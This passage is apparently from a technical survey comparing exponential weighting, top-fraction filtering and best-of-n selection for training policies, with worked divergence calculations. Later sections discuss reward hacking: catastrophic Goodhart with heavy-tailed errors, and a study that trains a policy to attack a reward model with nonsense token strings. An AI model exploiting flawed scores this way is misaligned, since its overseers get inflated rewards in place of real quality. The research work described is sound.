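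The method's main practical attraction is that both networks learn by ordinary supervised regression. AWR scored 9,136 on a simulated cheetah, compared with 1,400 for reward-weighted regression, and 3,405 on a hopper, compared with 605. On a simulated humanoid, it scored 4,996, much worse than the 8,048 scored by soft actor-critic, a leading reinforcement learning algorithm. When Peng and colleagues trained AWR only on fixed recordings, it matched or beat the policies that had produced them.

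AWR estimates advantages for the average behaviour in its stored data, which may be much worse than the current policy. AWAC, or advantage weighted actor critic, keeps the exponential weights but trains a critic to estimate how good each action would be if the current policy acted afterwards. Nair and colleagues designed it for robots that start from demonstrations and then practise. On three tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, they began with 25 human demonstrations and 500 attempts by a cloned policy. AWAC learned to turn a pen with about 20 minutes' worth of further practice. Cloning the starting data succeeded 76% of the time on that task, but almost never on the other two, which were opening a door and moving a ball.

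AWAC's results come from weighting, a better critic and new experience together, so they don't show how much the weights contribute. Practice also changes the base distribution, because the KL limit is measured against all the stored data, including the robot's own attempts. If each round used only data from the latest policy and the scores stayed fixed, two rounds at β would have the same effect as one round at 2β.

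### The missing normaliser

The exact formula has a separate normaliser, Z(s), for each situation s, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The weight on a demonstration should therefore be exp(βA)/Z(s), but MARWIL, AWR and AWAC all use exp(βA) alone.

Suppose a second situation also has three recorded actions, with returns of 4, 6 and 8. The average weight is about 1.36 in the first situation and 2.84 in the second. Dividing by Z(s) would give the two situations equal influence on training. Without that division, the second has about twice as much influence as the first. The relative weights of the actions within each situation are the same either way.

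Wang, Xiong and colleagues showed that, in general, dropping Z(s) is equivalent to training on the same target policy with a different mix of situations. Exact advantages average to zero in each situation, so Z(s) is at least 1 and tends to be larger where the advantages vary more. Like subtracting each situation's average return, dividing by Z(s) matters only when the network can't fit every situation. Without the division, such a network is fitted more closely to the situations where the choice of action makes the most difference.

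As Nair and colleagues note, earlier papers generally left out the normaliser without justifying it. Their own justification is that the data's mix of situations already differs from what the new policy will encounter, so preserving that mix has limited value. They also tested AWAC with an estimate of Z(s) based on ten sampled actions:

| Task | Success with estimated Z(s) | Success without Z(s) |
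|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 84% | 98% |
| Opening a door | 0% | 95% |
| Moving a ball | 0% | 54% |

The gap is large, but it is stronger evidence about the effect of estimating Z(s) badly than about the effect of Z(s) itself. Nair and colleagues estimated Z(s) by averaging an exponential over only ten samples, which is noisy, and they drew those samples from the current policy, whereas the exact normaliser is an average over the base distribution.

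### What the weights preserve

Supporters of exponential weighting value three of its properties in particular.

**Every demonstration keeps some weight.** Kang (2026) shows in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that if all scores lie between −B and B, every probability ratio lies between exp(−2βB) and exp(2βB), so nothing that was possible under μ becomes impossible. A filter can discard the only demonstration of how to recover from a particular mistake, while exponential weighting always gives it some weight. With β = 1, though, the worst of the five demonstrations has only about 1% of the weight, and a network may learn almost nothing from it.

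**Large differences in quality count for more than small ones.** Under the tilt, each extra point of score multiplies the odds of one action over another by exp(β). With β = 1, a demonstration that scores one point more than another gets 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores three points more gets 20 times. These relative weights don't depend on what else is in the dataset. A top-fraction filter gives equal weight to everything it keeps, and adding several excellent demonstrations can push out ones it previously kept.

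This sensitivity requires accurate score magnitudes, and learning these takes more data than learning which answer is best. Kang studied language models that learn scores from n human comparisons, assuming that the best answer to each prompt is clearly better than the rest. The expected loss from choosing the wrong top answer shrinks exponentially with n. For recovering the whole tilt, the existing bound shrinks only as 1/n.

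**Small errors in the scores have small effects.** If one demonstration's score is wrong by 0.1 and β = 1, its share of the weight changes by at most about 0.025, without the jump that occurs at a filter's cutoff. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss from tilting by an inaccurate score. Measured on the KL-penalised objective with the true score, the loss is at most the product of β/2, the variance of the error, and a factor for how well the data used to measure the error cover the possible tilts. Halving every error cuts the bound to a quarter or less.

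The larger β is, the smaller an error must be to leave the weights nearly unchanged. Peng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.05, which is β = 20 in the convention used here, so an error of 0.1 multiplies a weight by 7.4. The filter's jumps also barely change the average score, because a small error can only swap demonstrations with nearly equal scores. The behaviour may still change a lot if the swapped demonstrations show different ways of doing the task. A filter with a smoothed threshold, like the one in the bounded-ratio work described earlier, also avoids the jumps.

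### Exponential weighting in 2026

The exponential tilt is now most widely used as the target for training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without training a separate reward model. Dandapanthula and colleagues note that, in the ideal case, both aim for the tilt of the original model. Both methods usually adjust the model directly instead of reweighting a fixed set of demonstrations.

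In robotics, the weights are still applied to recorded actions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained robots to search for objects that they couldn't initially see. During training, the critic had access to extra information, such as the output of an object detector, while the policy had only the sensors it would use later. The critic could therefore give a high weight to looking in the right place even when the policy couldn't know in advance which place was right. Across eight tasks, this worked better than plain cloning and than AWR without the extra information.

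The garment-folding entry in *Learning to Fold* applies its weights through sampling instead of the loss. It limits each advantage A to between −2 and 2 and draws video frames with probability proportional to exp(A), so the best frames are about 55 times as likely to be drawn as the worst.

Weighted sampling also affects anything else the network is trained to predict. The folding network also predicts whether an attempt will succeed, and it would overestimate the chance of success if it were trained mostly on good frames. The system therefore weights the loss for these predictions by the inverse of each frame's sampling probability, and leaves the loss for actions uncorrected.

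The entry placed first among 62 teams in simulation, with 79.63% success, and second in the real-world final. Its developer, Ilia Larchenko, chose reweighting partly because the usual policy-gradient methods need action probabilities, which are hard to obtain from this type of robot policy. He also worried that pushing the policy away from bad actions would often push it towards invalid ones. Both reasons would support filtering just as well. The system also used the advantage as an input to the policy, and Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons, so the competition results can't isolate the effect of the weights.

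Some systems draw samples from the tilt and then imitate them with equal weight. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use the logarithm of a language model's own probability for an answer as the score. The tilt is then μ raised to the power 1 + β. At the junction where drivers turn left 70% of the time, β = 1 would raise the share of left turns to about 84%. Sampling whole answers from this distribution is slow, so they do it once, in advance, and train a copy of the model on the results. On reasoning tasks, the copy could match or exceed the slow sampler's performance and took much less computation to run. The gains depended on whether the answers with high probability under the model were also correct.

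### Which limit fits the problem

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan has observed that the quantilizer's distinctive feature is its optimality theorem, since the KL penalty in RLHF also keeps a policy close to a trusted one. He adds that KL-constrained reinforcement learning, if carried out perfectly, is optimal under a similar criterion. He notes that in practice, algorithms such as PPO seem to fall short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

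For the five demonstrations, the filter has the higher average score when both rules have the same maximum probability ratio, and exponential weighting has the higher average when both have the same KL divergence. Each proof assumes a different limit, so neither can show which rule is better, and the dispute is over which limit fits the problem.

The case for limiting KL divergence is strongest when the main worry is that the scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the data. Peng and colleagues introduced their limit because they estimate a new policy's improvement from situations the old policy visited, and the estimate is good only while the two policies behave similarly. Wang, Xiong and colleagues cite a bound on the estimate's error, and the bound depends on the average difference between the policies, which KL divergence controls. Taylor's limit on every ratio fits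 better when the main worry is that a single rare action may do unmeasured harm.

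## How far each rule moves from the demonstrations

Whether filtering or exponential weighting stays closer to the demonstrators depends on the measure of distance. For the five demonstrations with scores 1 to 5, exponential weighting with β = 1 is closer by KL divergence, but the top-40% filter is closer by the largest probability ratio.

### Why the measures agree for a filter

A very large ratio on rare behaviour has little effect on KL divergence. Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order α, and a higher order gives large ratios more influence:

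D_α = log(E[ratio^α]) / (α − 1),

where E is the average under μ. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. It never falls as α rises.

Under a filter, the ratio is 1/q with probability q and zero otherwise. The average of ratio^α is therefore q × (1/q)^α, so D_α equals ln(1/q) for every order. A top-10% filter is 2.303 nats from μ, whether measured by KL divergence, D_α of any higher order, or the logarithm of the largest ratio. A policy's KL divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of its largest ratio, so a filter has the highest KL divergence possible for a policy with the same largest ratio.

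For exponential weighting the measures separate. The logarithm of the ratio is βr − ψ(β), where ψ(β) = log Z is the logarithm of the normaliser. The slope of ψ, written ψ′(β), equals the average score under the tilt, so averaging the log ratio gives

KL = βψ′(β) − ψ(β).

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also shows that this KL divergence rises with β at a rate of β times the variance of the scores under the tilt. The average score rises with β at a rate equal to that variance, so a small increase in the average score adds β nats of divergence per point, and this amount grows as selection gets sharper.

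For exponential weighting, the divergence of order α from the demonstrations is (ψ(αβ) − αψ(β))/(α − 1). With β = 1, the five demonstrations give 0.61 nats for KL (order 1), 0.85 for order 2 and 1.16 for the logarithm of the largest ratio (order ∞). The top-40% filter gives 0.92 nats at every order.

### Chi-squared divergence and effective sample size

Order 2 has a practical meaning, because it determines the effective sample size. It is a rescaled version of the chi-squared divergence, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, define as

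χ²(π‖μ) = Σ π(a)²/μ(a) − 1.

The χ² divergence is the variance of the probability ratio under μ, and D₂ = log(1 + χ²). Both are zero when the policy copies μ exactly.

In a large dataset, the effective sample size divided by the number of demonstrations N approaches 1/(1 + χ²). *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses this fraction to check how much of a candidate pool still supports a selection rule.

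For a filter, 1 + χ² is 1/q, so the effective fraction is simply q. For exponential weighting,

1 + χ² = E[exp(2βr)] / E[exp(βr)]².

Aminian and colleagues prove that this quantity rises with β and, for bounded scores, levels off at 1 divided by the probability of the top-scoring behaviour under μ. For the five demonstrations, that limit is 5. At β = 1, the value is 2.34, which corresponds to an effective fraction of 43%.

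A designer can also estimate the KL divergence from the weights, without knowing μ or Z. The estimate is log N minus the entropy of the weights after they are divided by their total. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that on average this estimate overshoots the true divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever the sample size. There is no similar bound on how far it can undershoot. The estimate can't exceed log N, so with 20 demonstrations it is never more than 3 nats, even if the true divergence is larger.

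### A worked case with normal scores

Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution. Then ψ(β) = β²/2, and exponential weighting shifts the distribution up by β without changing its width. The average score is β, the KL divergence is β²/2 and the effective fraction is exp(−β²). The divergence of order α is αβ²/2, which grows without limit as α increases, so the ratio has no maximum.

The table compares a top-10% filter with exponential weighting at three settings of β, each chosen to match the filter on one quantity. The last row is best-of-10 sampling, which draws ten behaviours from μ and returns the one with the highest score.

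| Rule | Average score | KL (nats) | Effective sample | Largest ratio | Probability on the base's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10% filter | 1.755 | 2.303 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Exponential, same KL (β = 2.146) | 2.146 | 2.303 | 1% | No limit | 43% |
| Exponential, same average score (β = 1.755) | 1.755 | 1.540 | 4.6% | No limit | 28% |
| Exponential, same effective sample (β = 1.517) | 1.517 | 1.151 | 10% | No limit | 21% |
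| Best of 10 | 1.539 | 1.403 | 19% | 10 | 9.6% |

Exponential weighting has a higher average score than the filter at equal KL divergence (2.146 to 1.755), but a lower one at equal effective sample size (1.517 to 1.755). A limit on the largest ratio rules out exponential weighting, because with normal scores and any β above zero, the ratio exceeds any limit once the score is high enough.

At equal effective sample size, the filter beats exponential weighting, but the best rule gives zero weight below a cutoff and weights that rise linearly above it. With an effective sample of 10%, this rule averages about 1.87.

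A small effective sample size makes the learned policy depend on a handful of demonstrations. The filter trains on 100 of 1,000 demonstrations, while exponential weighting at the same KL divergence would have an effective sample size of about 10. The value calculated from the data will usually be higher, because the formula depends heavily on scores above 4.3, which occur about once in 100,000 draws. A dataset of 1,000 rarely contains one, so its weights are more even than they would be in a very large dataset.

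### Where the probability goes

The filter makes everything in the top tenth ten times as likely, so the top 1% of the base distribution gets 10% of the probability and the top 0.1% gets 1%. Exponential weighting at the same KL divergence puts 43% on the top 1% and 17% on the top 0.1%. If high-scoring behaviours might have drawbacks that the score doesn't measure, a designer would most want to limit how much more likely these top behaviours become.

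Exponential weighting also leaves about 19% of the probability on behaviour outside the top tenth, which the filter drops entirely. At the gentler setting, β = 1.517, that share is 41%. This explains how the gentler setting can put twice as much probability as the filter on the top 1% and still have a lower average score.

### Mild and strict selection

The top-10% filter is only one setting, and the comparison changes with q. The next table gives average scores, again for standard normal scores.

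| Share the filter keeps | Filter | Exponential, same KL | Exponential, same effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.195 | 0.459 | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.798 | 1.177 | 0.833 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 2.146 | 1.517 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 3.035 | 2.146 |

The KL column also shows the best that any rule could do. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that when rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K). Exponential weighting reaches that limit here. The filter gets 42% of the possible gain when it drops the worst tenth, 82% when it keeps the best tenth and 88% when it keeps the best hundredth. A mild filter is inefficient because it treats everything above a low bar alike, so it barely favours excellent behaviour over mediocre.

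At equal effective sample size, the filter does better than exponential weighting only when it keeps less than about 42% of the data. When it keeps more than that, exponential weighting does better on both budgets. At a 30% cutoff, which is common in recent robotics work, the filter reaches 1.16 and exponential weighting reaches 1.10.

These figures depend on the shape of the score distribution. If scores have a maximum, as those of the five demonstrations do, exponential weighting also has a largest ratio, which can be below the filter's at small β. When selection is gentle, the normal formula still holds approximately for most scores. Calculations by Choi and colleagues imply that a small KL divergence d raises the average score by about σ√(2d), with a correction for skew.

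### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the best of n draws from μ, has features of both rules and needs no training or weights. Let F be the fraction of μ that scores below a given behaviour. The behaviour wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability F^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the one that produced it, so its probability ratio is

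n × F^(n−1).

At the very top F is 1, and the ratio reaches its maximum of n. Under best-of-n the average of log F is −1/n, which gives a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The effective fraction for best-of-n is (2n − 1)/n². These formulas assume no ties. If many behaviours share the top score, best-of-n stays closer to μ, because it picks among them at random.

Best-of-n resembles a filter in using only ranks and having a firm limit on the ratio, and it resembles exponential weighting in having no cutoff. Choi and colleagues write it as an exponential tilt with log F as the score and n − 1 as the inverse temperature. Best-of-10 and the top-10% filter both have a largest ratio of 10, but best-of-10 draws 35% of its outputs from outside the top tenth, because that share of random batches of ten contains nothing from the top tenth. This makes it milder than the filter by every other measure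 in the table, with a lower average score. RAFT keeps the best of K answers, so it is gentler than a filter with q = 1/K, although both have the same limit on the ratio.

Best-of-n can't make very small adjustments, because even n = 2 moves 0.193 nats from μ. Choi and colleagues had checked their predictions only up to 0.10 nats, and just 4 of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined fell within that range. All four had n = 2 and at least 85% of the items tied for the top score.

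### How close best-of-n comes to the tilt

Several recent papers use best-of-n as a substitute for exponential weighting, because sampling exactly from a language model's exponentially weighted distribution, or tilt, would require summing over every possible continuation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of candidates to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilt with the same average score by at most 0.007 nats. The gap for ordinary best-of-10 on such scores is about 0.005 nats.

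The match is much looser for normal scores. Best-of-10 averages 1.539 at 1.403 nats, while exponential weighting reaches the same average at 1.184 nats, 0.22 lower. Khalaf and colleagues note that replacing any continuous score with its rank spreads the scores evenly. This leaves best-of-n unchanged but changes exponential weighting, which depends on the scores' magnitudes. Their result therefore shows that best-of-Poisson is close to exponential weighting of ranks, but it is weaker evidence about exponential weighting of raw scores.

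*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) identifies exactly when best-of-n and the tilt coincide for a single draw. The score must have an upper limit, and the amount by which behaviours fall short of it must follow an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)/β. The raw score is then a constant times the logarithm of the rank, plus another constant, which fits the log-rank formula above.

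They also study long outputs in which each step depends on the one before and the rewards of the steps add up. As the output gets longer, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilt, divided by the length, shrinks to zero, provided n grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per step, 100 steps need about 22,000 samples, and 1,000 steps need far more than anyone could draw. The total KL divergence may still grow, but more slowly than the length.

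Aouad and colleagues ran the same experiment with best-of-n and with exponential weighting. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model, then used them to select among 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. Under both rules, the best achievable gain, as judged by the large model, grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under exponential weighting. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%. This is good evidence that the growth law doesn't depend on the choice of rule. But two rules with the same growth law can still lead to different answers, so the experiment can't show that the rules are interchangeable on a given prompt.

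Soft best-of-n connects the two directly. It draws n candidates and then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(βr). With a very large β this is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large n it is the tilt. Phan and colleagues prove that its KL divergence from μ never exceeds that of the tilt it approximates. Its ratio also can't exceed n, since a behaviour can't be returned more often than it appears among the candidates. If the other candidates' weights add up to roughly their expected total, the ratio for a score r is about

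n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−β(r − m))), with m = ψ(β)/β.

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the bounded-ratio work in reinforcement learning, with n as the upper limit on the ratio, so soft best-of-n is a simple way to produce it.

### When a trained model replaces the exact tilt

The comparisons so far assume that each rule produces its ideal distribution, but a network trained towards the tilt may fall well short of it. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) tested this on generated molecules, using a model trained to reproduce exponential tilts of various strengths. At moderate strengths, the model achieved only 50–54% of the exact tilt's change in the predicted property. At stronger tilts, best-of-n had the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but it required n times as much sampling.

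Choi and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model with DPO. At an average of 0.04 nats from the original model, the gain was about half of what the exact tilt would have given at the same distance, measured by a reward model not used in training. A measured KL divergence therefore shows how far a model has moved, but not whether it got the best score available at that distance.

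### A filter in place of the tilt

Some methods derive the tilt as their target but train on a top fraction because it is easier. Koo, Park and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated robot manipulation in *Drifting Field Policy* and analyse the resulting gap. Their ideal target is the exponential tilt of a slowly updated copy of the policy, with a critic's estimates as the scores. They can't sample from that target directly, so they draw 16 candidate actions from the copy, keep the K with the highest scores (2 or 4, depending on the benchmark) and train the policy towards those with equal weight.

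They prove that as the number of candidates grows with the kept fraction fixed, the training target becomes a top-fraction filter. They then bound the difference between the filter's training loss and the tilt's:

difference in loss ≤ C × (average total variation between filter and tilt).

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Choosing the kept fraction to suit β reduces the total variation between the distributions the two rules produce, but in general no choice brings it to zero.

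When scores are normally distributed, the closest tilt to a top-10% filter has a β of about 1.75. The total variation between them is still 0.51, so about half of the probability would have to move to turn one into the other.

The constant C can also be very large. It depends on the range of possible actions and on the bandwidth, the distance over which the training method treats actions as similar. For the method's usual similarity function, C grows exponentially with the square of the range divided by the bandwidth. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows that the bias is finite and identifies its source, but doesn't give a tight estimate of its size.

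The filter worked well all the same. The full method succeeded 95.8% of the time on average across 12 tasks, compared with 86.8% for the strongest alternative. Part of that lead came from the type of network, which averaged 88.4% without the top-K training. The choice of K mattered too:

| Actions kept out of 16 | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.8% |
| 2 | 91.9% |
| 4 | 95.6% |
| 8 | 92.5% |

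Most of the loss at K = 1 came from tasks with three cubes, where success was 54.5%, compared with 90.4% at K = 4. These tests vary how strict the filter is, so they support moderate selection over copying only the best action. They can't show whether exponential weights on the same 16 candidates would have done better.

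## What each rule does when the highest scores are wrong

One badly wrong score can ruin exponential weighting while barely affecting a top-fraction filter. But if wrong scores are common enough to fill the top of the ranking, filtering fails too, and a stricter filter does worse than a milder one.

### One wrong score in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 demonstrations have accurate scores that follow a standard normal distribution, so the highest is usually a little above 3. One more demonstration has a true score of 0, but a logging fault records it as 8.

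A top-10% filter keeps the faulty record along with about 99 others and gives each about 1% of the weight. Exponential weighting at β = 2.146, which matches the filter's KL divergence when scores are accurate, gives the faulty record more than 99.9% of the weight. Before normalization, its weight is exp(17.2), or about 29 million, and the other 1,000 weights add up to about 10,000.

| Rule | Weight on the faulty record | Average true score |
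|---|---|---|
| Top-10% filter | 1% | 1.74 |
| Exponential, β = 2.146 | More than 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Exponential, β lowered to 0.86 | 40% | 0.52 |
| Zero below a cutoff, rising linearly above it | 7% | 1.73 |

In the third row, β is reduced until the KL divergence is back to the filter's 2.303 nats. The faulty record still gets 40% of the weight, and selection among the accurate records is much weaker. The last row shows the rule that gave the highest average score for a given effective sample size, which was set to 10% before the fault.

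Exponential weighting is safer when β is small. The faulty record gets about 5% of the weight at β = 0.5, but 64% at β = 1. Capping the weights also limits the record's influence.

### Light and heavy tails

How often extreme scores occur depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly P(r > x), the probability that a score r exceeds x, falls as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential, so that exp(tx) × P(r > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

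With a heavy upper tail, the normaliser Z = E[exp(βr)] is infinite for every positive β. Scores above x contribute at least exp(βx) × P(r > x) to this average, and by the definition of a heavy tail, that product is unbounded. The best value of the KL-penalised objective, (1/β) log Z, is therefore also infinite. No policy is optimal, because moving some probability to higher scores always improves the objective.

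The exponential distribution is a borderline case. If P(r > x) = exp(−x), Z is finite for β < 1 and infinite for β ≥ 1.

Z is always finite in a finite dataset, so the problem shows up as nearly all the weight falling on a few records. If P(r > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, the best of 1,000 scores is typically about 10 and the second best about 7.9. At β = 2.146, the best record then gets about 99% of the weight, even if every score is accurate.

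### Unlimited score for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, some policy has an average score as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. Their construction picks a high score t and raises the total probability of all scores above t to c/t, scaling down everything else to compensate. This adds roughly c or more to the average score. The KL cost is at most about

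(c/t) × log(1/P(r > t)),

and under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero.

With the 1/x³ tail, the base average is 1.5. Taking c = 10 and t = 1,000 puts 1% of the probability on scores above 1,000 and raises the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence from μ of 0.15 nats. Raising t to a million gives the same average with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The policy with t = 1,000 makes scores above 1,000 ten million times as likely as they were under μ. A filter with q = 0.1 makes any behaviour at most 10 times as likely, and its average score is about 3.2.

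Suppose the score is the true value V plus an error X, and only the error has a heavy tail. The policies in the construction gain unlimited score, but their true value stays close to the base average, because a small KL divergence can change a light-tailed quantity only slightly, as a second theorem shows. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They extend the result to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. The result shows that such policies exist, but whether training would find one depends on the training process.

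Their result for light tails is more encouraging. If V and X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. The reason is that exp(β(V + X)) equals exp(βV) × exp(βX), so exponential weighting tilts V exactly as it would if the scores had no error. (This requires tails thinner than every exponential, as normal tails are. Otherwise Z becomes infinite at some finite β.)

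### Limits that penalise large ratios more

Rényi divergence of a higher order gives large ratios more influence than KL does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the best policy under a limit on the divergence of order α, for any α above 1. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring behaviour, the weight on a behaviour with score r is proportional to

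max(r − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where t is a cutoff that depends on the limit. Order 2 gives the linear rule in the table above. As α rises, the weights above the cutoff flatten out and the rule approaches a top-fraction filter. As α falls towards 1, it approaches exponential weighting.

Higher orders also need weaker assumptions about the score distribution. Order 2 needs a finite variance, while a filter needs only a finite average. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a broad family of tails, including some heavy ones, any limit of order above 1 keeps the gain in average score finite.

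One experiment tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on rewards with artificially heavy tails. The size of each reward was raised to the power 6, 8 or 10, and its sign was kept. With a power of 8, rewards of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. A stronger reward model's rating of the answers rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

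This comparison somewhat favours the higher orders because all the penalties had the same coefficient. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so the higher orders penalised the same change more. The transformation preserves the ranking, so a top-fraction filter applied to a fixed set of answers would keep the same answers at every power.

Extreme scores can also be correct. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns have heavy tails, and that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Filtering by rank discards the same information, because it gives a tenfold profit the same weight as any other profit it keeps.

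### When error fills the top of the ranking

A filter limits the weight on each record, but it still favors records that rank high because of scoring errors. Suppose 1% of demonstrations are average in quality but wrongly scored above all the others, and the remaining 99% have accurate, normally distributed scores.

| Share the filter keeps | Average true score, all scores accurate | Average true score, 1% faulty |
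|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.72 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0 |

The faulty records make up a tenth of what the 10% filter keeps, half of what the 2% filter keeps, and all of what the 1% filter keeps. The 1% filter does no better than plain imitation.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for agents that accept anything above a score threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of what they accept falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. In that case, an extreme score usually comes from an extreme error and an ordinary true value. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit as the threshold rises. For example, when value and error are both standard normal, each extra point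 of score adds half a point of true value on average.

Even when errors have light tails, selection can gain nothing in the limit if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scores are accurate for demonstrations more than one standard deviation from average quality. The rest have normally distributed errors with a larger spread than quality itself. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but at high thresholds, middling demonstrations with large positive errors vastly outnumber excellent ones with accurate scores. If the errors also favour harmful behaviour, the result can be worse than plain imitation.

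### Should a filter drop the very top too?

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, one might keep the 90th to 99th percentiles and discard the top 1%. In the example with 1% faulty scores, this removes exactly those records and raises the average true score from 1.62 to 1.80. If all the scores are accurate, the average falls from 1.76 to 1.65. With one faulty record in about a thousand, the average falls from 1.74 to about 1.65, because the filter had already limited that record to 1% of the weight.

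Discarding the highest-scoring demonstrations helps exponential weighting much more than it helps a filter. With the single faulty record and β = 2.146, discarding the top 1% raises the average true score from almost zero to about 1.46. A filter benefits only when errors are common near the top.

Someone who knew the error distribution could do better than either fixed cutoff by calculating the expected true value at each score. The *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, works through several cases, including one where each action's error is normally distributed but its spread varies randomly from action to action. Moderate scores then have the highest expected true value, and very high scores give almost no information about quality, because they mostly come from actions with widely spread errors.

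In another of the AISC report's examples, errors come from several sources with different averages, and expected value rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases. Removing the top scores would leave the other low-value regions in place. The report also finds that a mistaken belief about the errors can bring back the original problem. There is little reason for a filter to discard the top-ranked demonstrations without some evidence about where the errors lie, such as a check of those demonstrations by hand.

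### Lucky outcomes

A score can also be wrong because it records one outcome rather than the average. In the slot-machine example, the first arm pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, the second always pays 0.9, and two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first arm. Wang and colleagues point out that weighting by observed return favours the first arm at every temperature, even though the second pays more on average.

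In this example, the total weights on the first and second arms' pulls are in the ratio 1 + exp(β) to exp(0.9β), so the first arm always gets more weight. The second arm's share peaks at about 42%, when β is about 2.2. A policy that pulled the arms in those proportions would earn 0.67 per pull.

The filter does slightly better at its best setting. The top two thirds of pulls include the first arm's wins and all of the second arm's pulls, so a policy that copies them chooses each arm half the time and earns 0.70. Copying only the top third earns 0.50.

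Exponential weighting systematically favours actions with variable outcomes. If an action's returns are normal with average v and standard deviation s, its average weight is the same as if it always scored v + βs²/2. At β = 2.146 and s = 1, this adds more than one point to its score. A strict filter has a similar bias, since an action with more variable returns reaches the top more often. But if weights are proportional to the payout, an action's average weight depends only on its average payout, which is consistent with Goschin and colleagues' finding that their proportional variant optimises the expected value.

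The remedy described earlier for filters, scoring actions by a critic's estimate of their expected return, also works for exponential weighting. With exact estimates, exponential weighting favors the second arm once β exceeds about 1.7. But the critic must average over luck. Subtracting the situation's average value from a single observed return gives an advantage that still contains all the luck in that return.

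### Have reward models got heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts generated by a chat model rewards that looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether its rewards for random strings of tokens were light-tailed too. The smaller model's rewards for random strings looked light-tailed.

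They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward string they found 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.03 points of reward for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, too little to be a useful exploit. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. They found heavier tails when they trained a policy to attack a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model with strings of tokens that needn't make sense. Under a KL penalty, the target reward kept rising while a second reward model's rating rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both rose and levelled off. The second model was an older, automatic judge,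 so this is only indirect evidence about real quality, but the results suggest that tails measured on ordinary answers can understate the problem once a system optimises against the score.

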